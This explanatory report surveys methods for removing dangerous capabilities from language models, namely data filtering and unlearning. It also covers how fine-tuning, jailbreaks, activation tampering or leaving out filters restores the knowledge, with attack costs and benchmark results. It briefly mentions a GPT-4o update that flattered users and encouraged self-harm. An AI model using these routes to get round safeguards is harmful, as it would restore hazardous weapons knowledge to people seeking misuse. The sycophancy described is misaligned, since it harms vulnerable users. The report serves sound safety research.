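# Removing Dangerous Capabilities from AI Models: Methods, Incentives and Obstacles

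## What does it mean to remove a capability from an AI model?

Capability removal means changing an AI model, or its training, so that the model lacks a particular ability. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. Developers worry most about tasks that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. More familiar safety measures leave such an ability in place and are meant to keep people from using it.

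Researchers who work on removing capabilities worry about uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of carrying out a harmful task. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter protections for its model Claude Opus 4 because the company "could not rule out" significant help to people with only a basic scientific education who wanted weapons such as biological ones. OpenAI and Google gave similar warnings about their own models. Much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, the knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop a biological weapon.

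### How a model gains its abilities

A language model is a neural network, a stack of layers of simple processing units. Numbers called weights set how strongly each unit influences the next. Training adjusts these weights, which hold whatever the model has learned. Developers do not write rules for subjects such as medicine or French into the network.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The developer feeds the network a huge body of text, and for each token (a word or a piece of one) the network predicts what comes next. An algorithm then nudges the weights so that the true next token would have been slightly more probable. Researchers track progress with a number called the loss. For a text of T tokens it is

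L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A lower loss on medical text means better predictions of medical text, and researchers often use it as a rough gauge of how much medicine a model knows. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey that more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

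Models acquire abilities indiscriminately during pretraining. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Its developers trained it on English documents, but some of these quoted a sentence or two of French, which was enough for the model to learn some basic French.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into something people can use by showing it examples of good answers, then rewarding good responses and penalising bad ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that most of a model's core knowledge comes from pretraining. Post-training matters more for skills. It has driven a growing share of recent progress, and developers use it heavily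 for mathematics and programming. A developer who wants a model without a certain skill may therefore have to address both stages.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. It needs far less computing power than pretraining, and anyone who holds the weights can do it. A law firm might fine-tune a model to draft contracts. Fine-tuning can also train a model to refuse certain requests, and more fine-tuning can later undo those refusals.

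### Four reasons a model may not answer

Medicine is a convenient example because a leak from an experiment on it would not be a concern. Rathi and Radford used it as a stand-in because they could not afford to train models large enough to show truly dangerous abilities, and Glarou and Jaggi (2026) followed them in *DETER*. If someone asks a chatbot a medical question and gets nothing useful back, there are four possible explanations.

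A model may lack medical knowledge because it never learned it. Rathi and Radford trained models from scratch on educational web pages with the medical content removed, a method called data filtering. Their largest filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, while their results in other subjects barely changed. Instead of refusing open questions, these models answered with confident nonsense, including the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

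Or the developer erased the model's knowledge of medicine after the model learned it, which is the aim of unlearning. Rathi and Radford tried a widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU fine-tunes the network so that its internal activity on medical text moves toward a random pattern, while its activity on other text stays roughly the same.

A third possibility is that the model has medical knowledge, but developers have used refusal training to stop it from using that knowledge in its answers. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned chat models on consumer health questions paired with one-sentence refusals, and on ordinary requests paired with ordinary answers. One of those models had already been trained on all the medical text in the training data, and nothing in the refusal training removes that knowledge.

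Last, a system around the model may block the exchange without changing the model itself. A separate model, called a safety classifier, reads the question and the draft answer and stops either one if it looks medical.

Industry groups its methods in a similar way. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a Frontier Model Forum report on its member companies' practices, puts filtering and unlearning under "capability limitation", refusal training under "behavioral alignment" and classifiers under "detection and intervention". Most developers use several of these methods at once.

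It can be hard to tell whether a method has erased an ability or only hidden it. A model may fail every medical question after unlearning because its weights no longer hold the answers, or because the method keeps that knowledge from reaching the output. The second case is suppression, which makes a model less likely to show an ability that its weights still hold. Rathi and Radford's RMU model looks like an example. It started out worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models did, but its loss dropped steeply almost as soon as they began to fine-tune it on medical articles. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, also describes a state between suppression and true forgetting, in which the network's internal traces of the knowledge have weakened but not vanished.

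Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for something stricter. Let D be the training data and F the exact set of documents to forget. Unlearning succeeds, on their definition, if

Dist( 𝓛(Θ′), 𝓛(Θ_R) ) ≤ τ.

Here Θ′ is the model after treatment and Θ_R is a model trained from scratch on D without F. Training is partly random, so 𝓛 is the distribution of models each procedure can produce. Dist measures how far apart the two distributions are, and τ is a tolerance. The treated model should be nearly indistinguishable from one that never saw F. Yoon and colleagues complain that many studies skip this comparison and check only whether the model stops giving the right answers, a test that a model refusing every question would also pass.

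That complaint seems right, but the strict definition fits privacy and copyright better than weapons. Someone who wants a photograph or a novel deleted can point to the file, but nobody can list every document that contributes to an ability to work with dangerous viruses. If the text left after deletion is enough to teach that ability, a model could fully meet the strict definition and still have the ability. Safety researchers mostly use the word more loosely, to mean altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge or skills.

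One way to tell whether an ability has been removed or only suppressed is to try to restore it. Roland and colleagues fine-tune each treated model on a small, fixed sample from the subject, about half a million tokens in their main experiments, and record the best performance it reaches. If this small amount of training restores the ability, the weights probably still contained it. Slow recovery suggests that the model is learning the subject from scratch. The result depends on the size of the sample, because even a model that was never trained on the subject will learn some of it given enough data.

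### Why it matters who holds the weights

A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. Some developers also let customers fine-tune the model through that interface. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, publishing weights lets researchers examine a model directly, small developers adapt one to a minority language without spending hundreds of millions of dollars, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines.

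With a closed model, refusals and filters can prevent much of the misuse. Some users get past them with carefully worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, but the developer can watch for misuse, patch the weakness or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated in April 2025. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

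Once the weights are public, the outside filter is the easiest safeguard to defeat, because anyone running the model can leave the filter out. Removing refusals takes slightly more effort, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight language models that people have altered to disable safeguards. Once the refusals are gone, the only protection left inside the model is its lack of the dangerous capability.

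| Why the model gives no medical answer | Where the medical knowledge is | What a person with the weights has to do |
|---|---|---|
| It never learned medicine | Not in the weights, apart from scraps that the filter missed | Teach it medicine, or supply the facts along with the question |
| The developer erased medicine | Gone, weakened or merely hidden, depending on the method | Fine-tune it, sometimes only briefly |
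| It declines to answer | In the weights | Train the refusals away, or find a prompt that avoids them |
| An outside filter blocks it | In the weights | Run the model without the filter |

No one can recall an open-weight model once it has been released. Websites can stop hosting it, but copies remain on private machines in many countries. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem.

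A stolen closed model would be in the same position as an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but expressed doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-equipped attackers. Closed models are on average more capable than open ones, which makes them worth stealing. Removal therefore has some value for closed models too. It would also help against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model does not have. The case for removal is still weaker than for open-weight models, since a developer that keeps control of its model can rely on safety classifiers instead.

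### How researchers judge whether removal worked

Researchers call the subject that a method tries to remove the forget domain, and everything it tries to keep the retain domain. In the medical experiments, medicine is the forget domain, and the retain domain ranges from biology to philosophy. Researchers judge a method by how much of the forget domain it removes and how much of the retain domain it preserves. Meeting only one of these criteria is easy, because randomizing a model's weights removes all its medical knowledge, and leaving the model unchanged preserves all its biology. Removing one subject while keeping another is hardest when the two are closely related, so Rathi and Radford, like Glarou and Jaggi, measure biology separately from subjects further from medicine.

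If the weights may end up in other hands, it also matters how much further training it takes to restore the ability, which is called tamper resistance. Glarou and Jaggi measure it in tokens. They fine-tune the treated model on medical articles until it predicts unseen medical articles as well as a model that had the full training data from the start, and they assume the attacker uses whichever training settings get there fastest. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defender can only hope to make the job onerous. How onerous it needs to be depends on the attacker, since an obstacle that stops a hobbyist may not stop a government.

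The standard benchmark for dangerous subjects is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, 1,273 are on biology and 408 on chemistry, which leaves 1,987 for cybersecurity. Each question offers four answers, so guessing scores 25% on average. Successful removal should lower a model's score to about that level. A score far below 25% would be suspicious, since a model has to recognise right answers to avoid them consistently.

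The benchmark is called a "proxy" because a public exam on how to make a weapon would itself be a hazard. The specialists who wrote the questions instead asked about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. Li and colleagues also set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. When they tested two models on these questions, the scores were close to those on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions indicate how much of the more hazardous knowledge a model has, at least for those two models and that one unlearning method.

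Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, whereas one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. Even a low score is not conclusive, because WMDP measures how far performance has fallen, as Yoon and colleagues point out, and cannot by itself distinguish removal from suppression. It also tests factual knowledge, not hands-on skill.

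Li and colleagues used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, to test what knowledge remained after unlearning. They focused on the subjects closest to those they were removing, because the overall score can hide losses in individual subjects. In the first version of their study, unlearning left general biology and computer science mostly intact but sharply reduced the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. They did not try to remove chemistry because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability.

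## Can a model be kept from learning a dangerous subject by filtering its training data?

Filtering can largely keep a model from learning a dangerous subject if the subject is a body of factual knowledge and the developer filters the data before pretraining begins. Researchers have trained models that have little knowledge of a filtered subject and perform about as well as unfiltered models on nearly everything else. But anyone with the weights and suitable texts can add the missing knowledge through further training, for a small fraction of the original training cost.

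### How a filter works

O'Brien and colleagues published the filter behind *Deep Ignorance* in detail. They trained language models on about 410 million web documents (about 500 billion tokens), and then on a final 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text with more science in it. They wanted to remove text on the biology behind biological weapons and keep the rest of biology. There were too many documents for people to read, and running a large language model over all of them would be expensive, so the filter works in stages.

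The filter first checks each document against a list of 6,178 scientific terms, which takes almost no compute, and flags any document that contains at least two of the terms. To build the list, O'Brien and colleagues gave a language model about 15,000 papers on the dangerous subject and had it pick out keywords that rarely appear in ordinary writing. They kept a term only if it appeared often enough in those papers compared with papers on general biology.

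A classifier then examines the documents the list has flagged. O'Brien and colleagues trained this small language model on labelled examples to estimate how likely a document is to be about the dangerous subject. Their best examples were all scientific papers, but the same facts can appear online in a lecture, an exam or a news article. So they had one language model rewrite the papers in those forms and another label about 75,000 real web documents.

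The classifier gives each document a score between 0 and 1, and the filter removes documents that score above a threshold chosen by the developer. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed about 2% of the documents in the final training stage, and with a threshold of 0.0105 it removed about 5%.

Finally, the developer can replace the removed text with harmless text. Otherwise, the filtered model trains on less text and may be worse for that reason alone, which would make it hard to compare fairly with an unfiltered model. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, avoided this by starting from a larger pool of documents, so that their filtered and unfiltered datasets were the same size.

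Filtering takes little computing compared with training. O'Brien and colleagues calculate that even their most thorough filtering added 0.83% to the computing needed to train one model.

### Missed documents and wrongly removed ones

A filter can miss a dangerous document or throw out a harmless one. Researchers measure the two errors with recall and precision:

recall = dangerous documents removed ÷ all dangerous documents

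precision = dangerous documents removed ÷ all documents removed.

On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the term list caught 98% of the dangerous documents (recall), but only 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous (precision). The low precision is unsurprising, because the list includes terms such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly" that also appear in harmless documents.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested a filter that accepts those false alarms. This "strong" filter deletes every document the list flags, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage. Their "weak" filter does the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it keeps flagged documents that the classifier labels harmless.

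Researchers often choose the filtering threshold that gives the best F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR ÷ (P + R). F1 treats removing harmless text and missing dangerous text as equally bad. A developer worried about weapons might reasonably prefer a lower threshold, which catches more dangerous text but also removes more harmless text.

Rathi and Radford measured how much labelling mistakes matter by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, but once the labels were bad, further errors did less additional harm. They also found that filtering aggressively partly compensates for labelling errors. A very low threshold for removing text eliminates nearly all the medical text and much of the harmless text, but a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. This worked in models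 of up to 521 million parameters (weights), though they performed somewhat worse in all areas.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists cost, filtering errors and damage to data quality as the main obstacles to filtering at scale. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) emphasizes labeling, because someone has to decide which of an enormous number of documents count as dangerous. An experiment at Anthropic shows how labeling can go wrong.

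### Anthropic's experiment

In August 2025 Chen and colleagues reported an attempt to filter information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. They compared six ways of identifying this information. The simplest searched for the names of dangerous things, and the most expensive gave a written description of what to flag to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's main models at the time.

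They had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they had language models write some by answering harmless science questions and questions from WMDP, the weapons-knowledge benchmark. The Sonnet classifier had the highest F1 score, 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Running Sonnet over the whole training set would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used the small model, and also tried a two-step filter combining it with Sonnet.

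Models trained on the two-step filter's output scored slightly higher on weapons questions than models trained with no filter, even though the two-step filter was expected to be an improvement. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones they had used for testing. They went back to using the small classifier alone.

With that filter, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. This sounds like very little, but guessing alone scores 25%, so only the part above 25% reflects knowledge. The share of that knowledge left after filtering was

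(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

About a third of it was gone. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points either way, so the loss could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%. At the threshold they chose, Chen and colleagues saw no significant drop in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology. When they filtered too aggressively, chemistry and biology declined first.

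The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so the experiment cannot show how well filtering works on a model that would otherwise know the subject well. Chen and colleagues also left open whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues addressed both gaps. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered in different ways, and one on unfiltered data for comparison. Each run took about five days on 128 specialised chips (GPUs), or roughly 15,600 GPU-hours.

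O'Brien and colleagues first had to deal with a weakness in WMDP. A model can score 46% on its biology questions without knowing any biology, by always picking the longest answer. Three other language models could each answer 405 of the questions correctly from the options alone, so the researchers also reported scores on the other 868. In a further test, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the other options, and took the most probable answer as its choice.

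| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All WMDP biology questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Without the easily guessed questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Answers scored one at a time | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the models could not compare options, filtering reduced their scores to about the level of guessing. On the full set of questions, it removed a little under half of the above-chance score, by the same calculation as before. Some of the remaining score probably came from skill at multiple-choice tests. General ability barely changed. Models trained with the weak filter even scored higher on general ability than those trained with no filter, mostly because of one reading test, but this is more likely to be noise than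 a benefit of knowing less biology.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models scored lower only because they had seen fewer biology exam questions and were worse at the format. They trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 99,000 extra multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points, and the gap between them remained.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to reteach the filtered models the removed subject. They fine-tuned them on scientific papers about it for up to 10,000 steps, or small updates to the weights, using about 300 million tokens in all. Safeguards added after pretraining have generally failed within a few dozen steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models outperformed the safeguards of this kind that the team tested by more than a factor of ten.

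Harmless fine-tuning can also undo some safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text, much as a company might adapt a model to its own documents. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activity on a dangerous subject. The filtered models performed no better on the dangerous subject than before, so ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to undo filtering by accident.

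Two of their results were less encouraging. After filtering out the true information, they added false information in its place, using scientific papers that a language model had rewritten to be wrong. This brought no clear improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subject. They also examined a 1.7-billion-parameter model that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than its unfiltered counterpart, and much easier to corrupt with a prompt full of bad examples.

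O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can get only from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Even where filtering works, the model can still use dangerous text that someone gives it.

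### What it costs to undo

The attacks on the *Deep Ignorance* models took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 GPUs. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), which has several authors from the UK AI Security Institute, estimates from this that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. It treats the 17 hours as covering four fine-tuning runs, which makes 34 GPU-hours in total and close to 10 for one full run. At $5 per GPU-hour, one run would cost about $50.

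O'Brien and colleagues do not make it entirely clear whether the four runs took 17 hours in total or 17 hours each. If they took 17 hours each, one attack would cost about $170. Either way, an attack takes a tiny amount of compute compared with the 15,600 GPU-hours of the original training.

The two teams also describe the endpoint differently. O'Brien and colleagues say their models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, while Maiwald and colleagues treat 10,000 steps as the most needed to recover the lost performance. By the first description, $50 buys only an attack that the model partly withstood. The difference matters little in practice, because O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

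The $50 covers only computing. Maiwald and colleagues note that the attacker would also need a suitable existing dataset and the knowledge to fine-tune a language model. The data may be the harder part. The WMDP questions and their accompanying text collections cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think that a good fine-tuning set could take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of experts' time. A set of truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble, but once someone has assembled it, others can copy it.

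Filtering is far more durable than unlearning, but it is still cheap to reverse. At $50 for 10,000 steps, each step costs half a cent, so a safeguard that fails after 50 steps costs an attacker 25 cents in computing. Filtering makes the attack 200 times as expensive, which is a large improvement but raises the cost to only $50.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, use chess to offer an explanation for why a model can so quickly pick up a subject it never learned. They trained small language models to predict the moves in recorded games. Some of the models were not trained to answer a check, a threat to the king that the player must deal with at once. Others learned to answer checks and then lost the skill, either because that training stopped or because the researchers used an unlearning method.

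When Marosi and Antal restored the missing training examples, models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire it as models that had once had it. This is the advantage of filtering over unlearning. But the never-taught models still needed less than 1% of the tokens that a new model needs, or 3% to 7.5% counting a short warm-up before the missing examples returned. They needed so few because they already knew how the pieces move and which moves tend to be good.

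A control experiment supports this reading. Marosi and Antal made up a false rule for answering checks by scrambling the names of the moves. A new model learned the false rule about as fast as the real one, but the never-taught models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the false rule as the real one. Their head start therefore came from what they knew about chess, not just from a trained model's general ability to learn quickly.

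The filter also removed less of the models' skill than one might expect. Marosi and Antal trained more models only on games without any checks, then tested them on positions with a check. These models ranked the player's actual move first among the legal replies 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on every kind of game.

Chess is very different from virology, but Marosi and Antal saw much the same with ordinary text. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model after removing 97% of the material on Rust, a programming language. At first, 18% of the Rust functions it wrote would compile, against 45% for an unfiltered model. They then continued training both models on unfiltered text, for up to 13% as many tokens as the filtered model's training had used. By the end, 37% of the filtered model's functions compiled, against 41% for the other model. The attacks on the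 *Deep Ignorance* models used only 0.055% as many tokens as their pretraining, so those models might have recovered further with more fine-tuning. Rust was probably easy to recover, since it resembles other programming languages that the model did learn.

Examples that the filter misses also make relearning easier. In the chess experiments, models trained on 3% of the relevant examples needed a quarter as much retraining as models trained on none. The effects of a filter with 97% recall could therefore be much easier to reverse than those of a perfect filter.

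It is also unclear how much of the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* comes from missing knowledge. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-tested two of the models with much shorter attacks and found that the filtered model's advantage could vanish or reverse without any change in either model's knowledge.

### Filtering words instead of documents

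A document filter keeps or discards a whole page. One page in Rathi and Radford's training data praised a water-saving greenhouse and mentioned *E. coli* and salmonella in passing. Removing the page would discard a lot of harmless text, but keeping it would leave a little medical content in the training data. Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead.

They tried two versions. In the milder one, called loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. The stricter one, called removal, also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never sees the original token.

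Labelling single words is harder than labelling pages. "Virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, and a filter should remove all three words of "insert the catheter", not only the last. Rathi and Radford used a tool that breaks an existing language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They picked out about 600 medical features, marked the tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, and extended the marks to neighbouring words. They then used these labels to train a small classifier that uses the words on both sides of each token.

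The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared token filtering with document filtering on models with 521 million parameters, varying the share of text each removed from 3% to 50%. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did.

To express how far a filter sets a model back, Rathi and Radford calculate a slowdown:

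slowdown = C ÷ C₀(L).

C is the computing used to train the filtered model, L is that model's loss on medical text, and C₀(L) is the computing that an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. The token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Its answers to consumers' health questions were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. Its only loss in other subjects was a small one in biology.

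The 7,000 figure measures how little medicine the model learned in pretraining, not how hard it would be for an attacker to teach it medicine afterwards. Marosi and Antal point out that fine-tuning Rathi and Radford's filtered models on less than 0.2% as many tokens as they were pretrained on was enough to bring them level with the unfiltered ones.

Token removal did prove harder to reverse than the alternatives. At 1.8 billion parameters, reversing it took 13 times as many tokens as reversing RMU, the unlearning method described earlier. Loss masking took 3 times as many tokens as RMU, and document filtering took 1.5 times as many.

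Glarou and Jaggi found a much smaller advantage in their own comparison, which used models of 113 million to 1 billion parameters. Token removal took 1.3 times as much fine-tuning to reverse as document filtering in the smallest model and 2.2 times as much in the largest. It also did more damage to the models' ability in biology. This is not quite a fair test of the trade-off, because Glarou and Jaggi had not set the two filters to remove equal amounts of medical ability. Still, both teams found token filtering harder to reverse, and only the size of the benefit is in doubt.

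The largest document-filtered model in Glarou and Jaggi's study needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such articles as well as the unfiltered model. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used about 3,000 times as much text. The models differ in size and subject, but how each study measured recovery probably matters too. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their style and vocabulary, which is easier than learning the facts needed to pass an exam.

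Token filtering may have a practical advantage when labels are poor. Rathi and Radford trained a stronger classifier on labels from a weak one. The stronger classifier outperformed the weak one when the labels were applied to tokens, but did worse than it when they were applied to documents. A developer with few experts to label text might therefore get better results by filtering tokens.

Rathi and Radford used the refusal training described earlier to test whether a model ignorant of a subject is harder to control when the subject comes up, as some researchers have worried. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model did well because it only had to tell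 familiar words from unfamiliar ones. But it was poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily train it to refuse questions on infectious disease while answering questions on neurology.

Filtering set Rathi and Radford's larger models back further than their smaller ones, and Maiwald and colleagues note that Roland and colleagues saw the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. But the larger the model, the smaller the share of its pretraining tokens that Rathi and Radford needed to reverse the filter. Marosi and Antal attribute both trends to general progress, since a more advanced model loses more from missing a subject's own examples but also needs fewer of them to catch up.

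Rathi and Radford say the first trend might eventually reverse, because a capable enough model could learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses. The largest models in any of these experiments have about 7 billion parameters, which is too small to show whether this would happen in the most capable systems.

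## Can a trained model be made to forget?

Filtering only helps before a model is trained. Unlearning alters a finished model, usually with a short round of fine-tuning, so it takes far less computing than training a new one. It can lower scores on tests of dangerous knowledge to about the level of guessing. But when researchers fine-tuned the treated models again, most of the lost knowledge usually came back within a few training steps, sometimes even when the new training text did not contain it. The methods that better resist this recovery either damage the model's other abilities or need much of the computing that a new training run would take.

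### Gradient ascent

The simplest form of unlearning runs training in reverse. Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the loss on a text goes down. Gradient ascent adjusts them so that the loss on forget-domain text goes up, which makes the model worse at predicting that text. Developers usually combine it with ordinary training on text they want the model to keep, so that the quantity they minimise is

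L = −L_F + α · L_R.

L_F is the loss on the forget domain, L_R is the loss on the retain domain, and α sets the weight on L_R. Setting α to zero gives pure gradient ascent. Researchers call the method gradient difference when α is positive.

Pure gradient ascent tends to wreck a model. The loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training therefore has no natural stopping point and keeps pushing the weights away from values that worked. The model also uses many of those weights for other tasks. It predicts a sentence about viruses partly with the weights it uses for grammar and general biology, so training can make it worse at that sentence by making it worse at language in general. Glarou and Jaggi, who use gradient ascent during pretraining instead of after it, also suspect that it can disrupt features that many tasks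 share.

*Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) reports that, after gradient ascent, a small model continued a passage from a Harry Potter book by repeating the word "Harry" over and over.

Li and colleagues applied LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, to Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model. The model's score on the WMDP biology questions fell only from 65.5% to 59.5%, while its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, fell from 7.33 to 1.00. But the outcome depends heavily on the model and the settings. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) used LLMU on a different model and reduced its biology score from 70.5% to 29.9%, while performance in other academic subjects fell by less than two points.

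### Representation Misdirection for Unlearning

Li and colleagues' own method, RMU, works on the model's activations, the numbers that each layer produces as it processes a text. The developer picks one layer and draws a random direction u, a vector of length 1. As *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a forum analysis of the method, explains, u then stays the same throughout the procedure. Fine-tuning minimises a loss with two parts:

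L_forget = average over dangerous text of ‖ a′(x) − c·u ‖²

L_retain = average over ordinary text of ‖ a′(x) − a(x) ‖²

L = L_forget + α · L_retain.

a(x) stands for the original model's activations at the chosen layer on text x, and a′(x) for those of the model being modified. The number c sets how far along u the activations should go. The first part pushes the activations on every dangerous passage toward the same meaningless target, so the later layers get little usable information. The second part keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values. Unlike gradient ascent, RMU has a fixed target, which is probably one reason it does less damage.

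In the first version of the method, Li and colleagues computed the direction rather than choosing it at random. They gave the original model two prompts, one telling it that it was a novice in a subject and one that it was an expert, and used the difference between the activations. Both versions change only a few layers, which keeps the computing requirements manageable for a model with 34 billion parameters. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as the ordinary text. They had also collected harmless biology papers, but found that text so close to the forget domain risked teaching the model what they were trying to remove.

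RMU's results were impressive for 2024. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had published. It scored 29.9% on WMDP biology, compared with 64.4% for the original model, while its score on MMLU, a broad academic exam, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

Li and colleagues had some evidence that unlearning did more than hide the knowledge. With the first version of the method, simple classifiers trained on the model's activations predicted the answers barely better than chance. An automated search for jailbreak prompts broke the untreated 34-billion-parameter model in under 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the treated one after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. They did not claim that unlearning would survive fine-tuning by someone who has the weights.

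### How much came back

Łucki and colleagues compared unlearning with refusal training on the same topics. They tested the RMU model and two versions of Zephyr-7B that they had trained themselves, one to refuse and the other to unlearn using negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler method related to gradient ascent. They then fine-tuned each model on ten examples from the retain domain, which by design excluded the knowledge being tested.

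The RMU model's biology score rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, close to the original 64.4%. The refusal-trained model's score rose from 27.9% to 57.0%, and the NPO model's from 29.5% to 52.7%. MMLU scores fell by less than two points. So RMU, the leading unlearning method of the time, was slightly easier to undo than refusal training. With a thousand such examples, all three models recovered fully. Łucki and colleagues also restored the RMU model's score without changing any weights, by cancelling the shift that unlearning had caused in its activations.

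Even text unrelated to biology can have this effect. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on general web pages brought biology scores back to about their original level for both RMU and LLMU, usually within 100 steps.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tried to recover the unlearned biology knowledge with prompts and by tampering with the model's weights or activations. The table shows four of the methods. TAR, explained below, trains a model against simulated attacks.

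| Model | WMDP biology after unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

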